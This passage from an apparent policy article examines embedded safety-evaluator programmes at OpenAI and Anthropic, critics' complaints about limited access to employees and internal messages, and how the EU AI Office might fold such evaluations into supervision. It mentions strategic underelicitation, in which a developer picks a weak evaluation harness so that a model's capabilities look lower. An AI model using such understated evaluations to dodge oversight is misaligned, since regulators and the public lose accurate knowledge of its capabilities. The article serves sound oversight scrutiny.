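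Critics think the programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that such evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The limits on talking to employees and reading messages seem the most damaging for detecting strategic underelicitation, because the only evidence of why a developer chose a weak harness may be what people wrote or said at the time.

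#### What embedded evaluators can't do

Both companies choose their evaluators and negotiate what each may examine. Anthropic says that evaluators it has previously worked with control their own methods and conclusions. The public sees only what remains after redaction. If an embedded evaluator gets a higher score than the company did, the company does not have to adopt it, although a published result would be hard to ignore and could give the EU's scientific panel grounds for an alert.

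Embedding could also make these organisations less available to the Commission, which has to consider their contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. METR now works inside both companies. Few people can test the most advanced models well, and most of the regulator's candidates may have recently worked with the companies it wants to check.

The AI Office is considering how such evaluations might fit into EU supervision. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027. The questions include what access evaluators should have, who settles disputes about widening an investigation, how long a company may delay publication, and whether a regulator should grade the evaluators. The call doesn't cover what should happen when an embedded evaluator's score is higher than the provider's.
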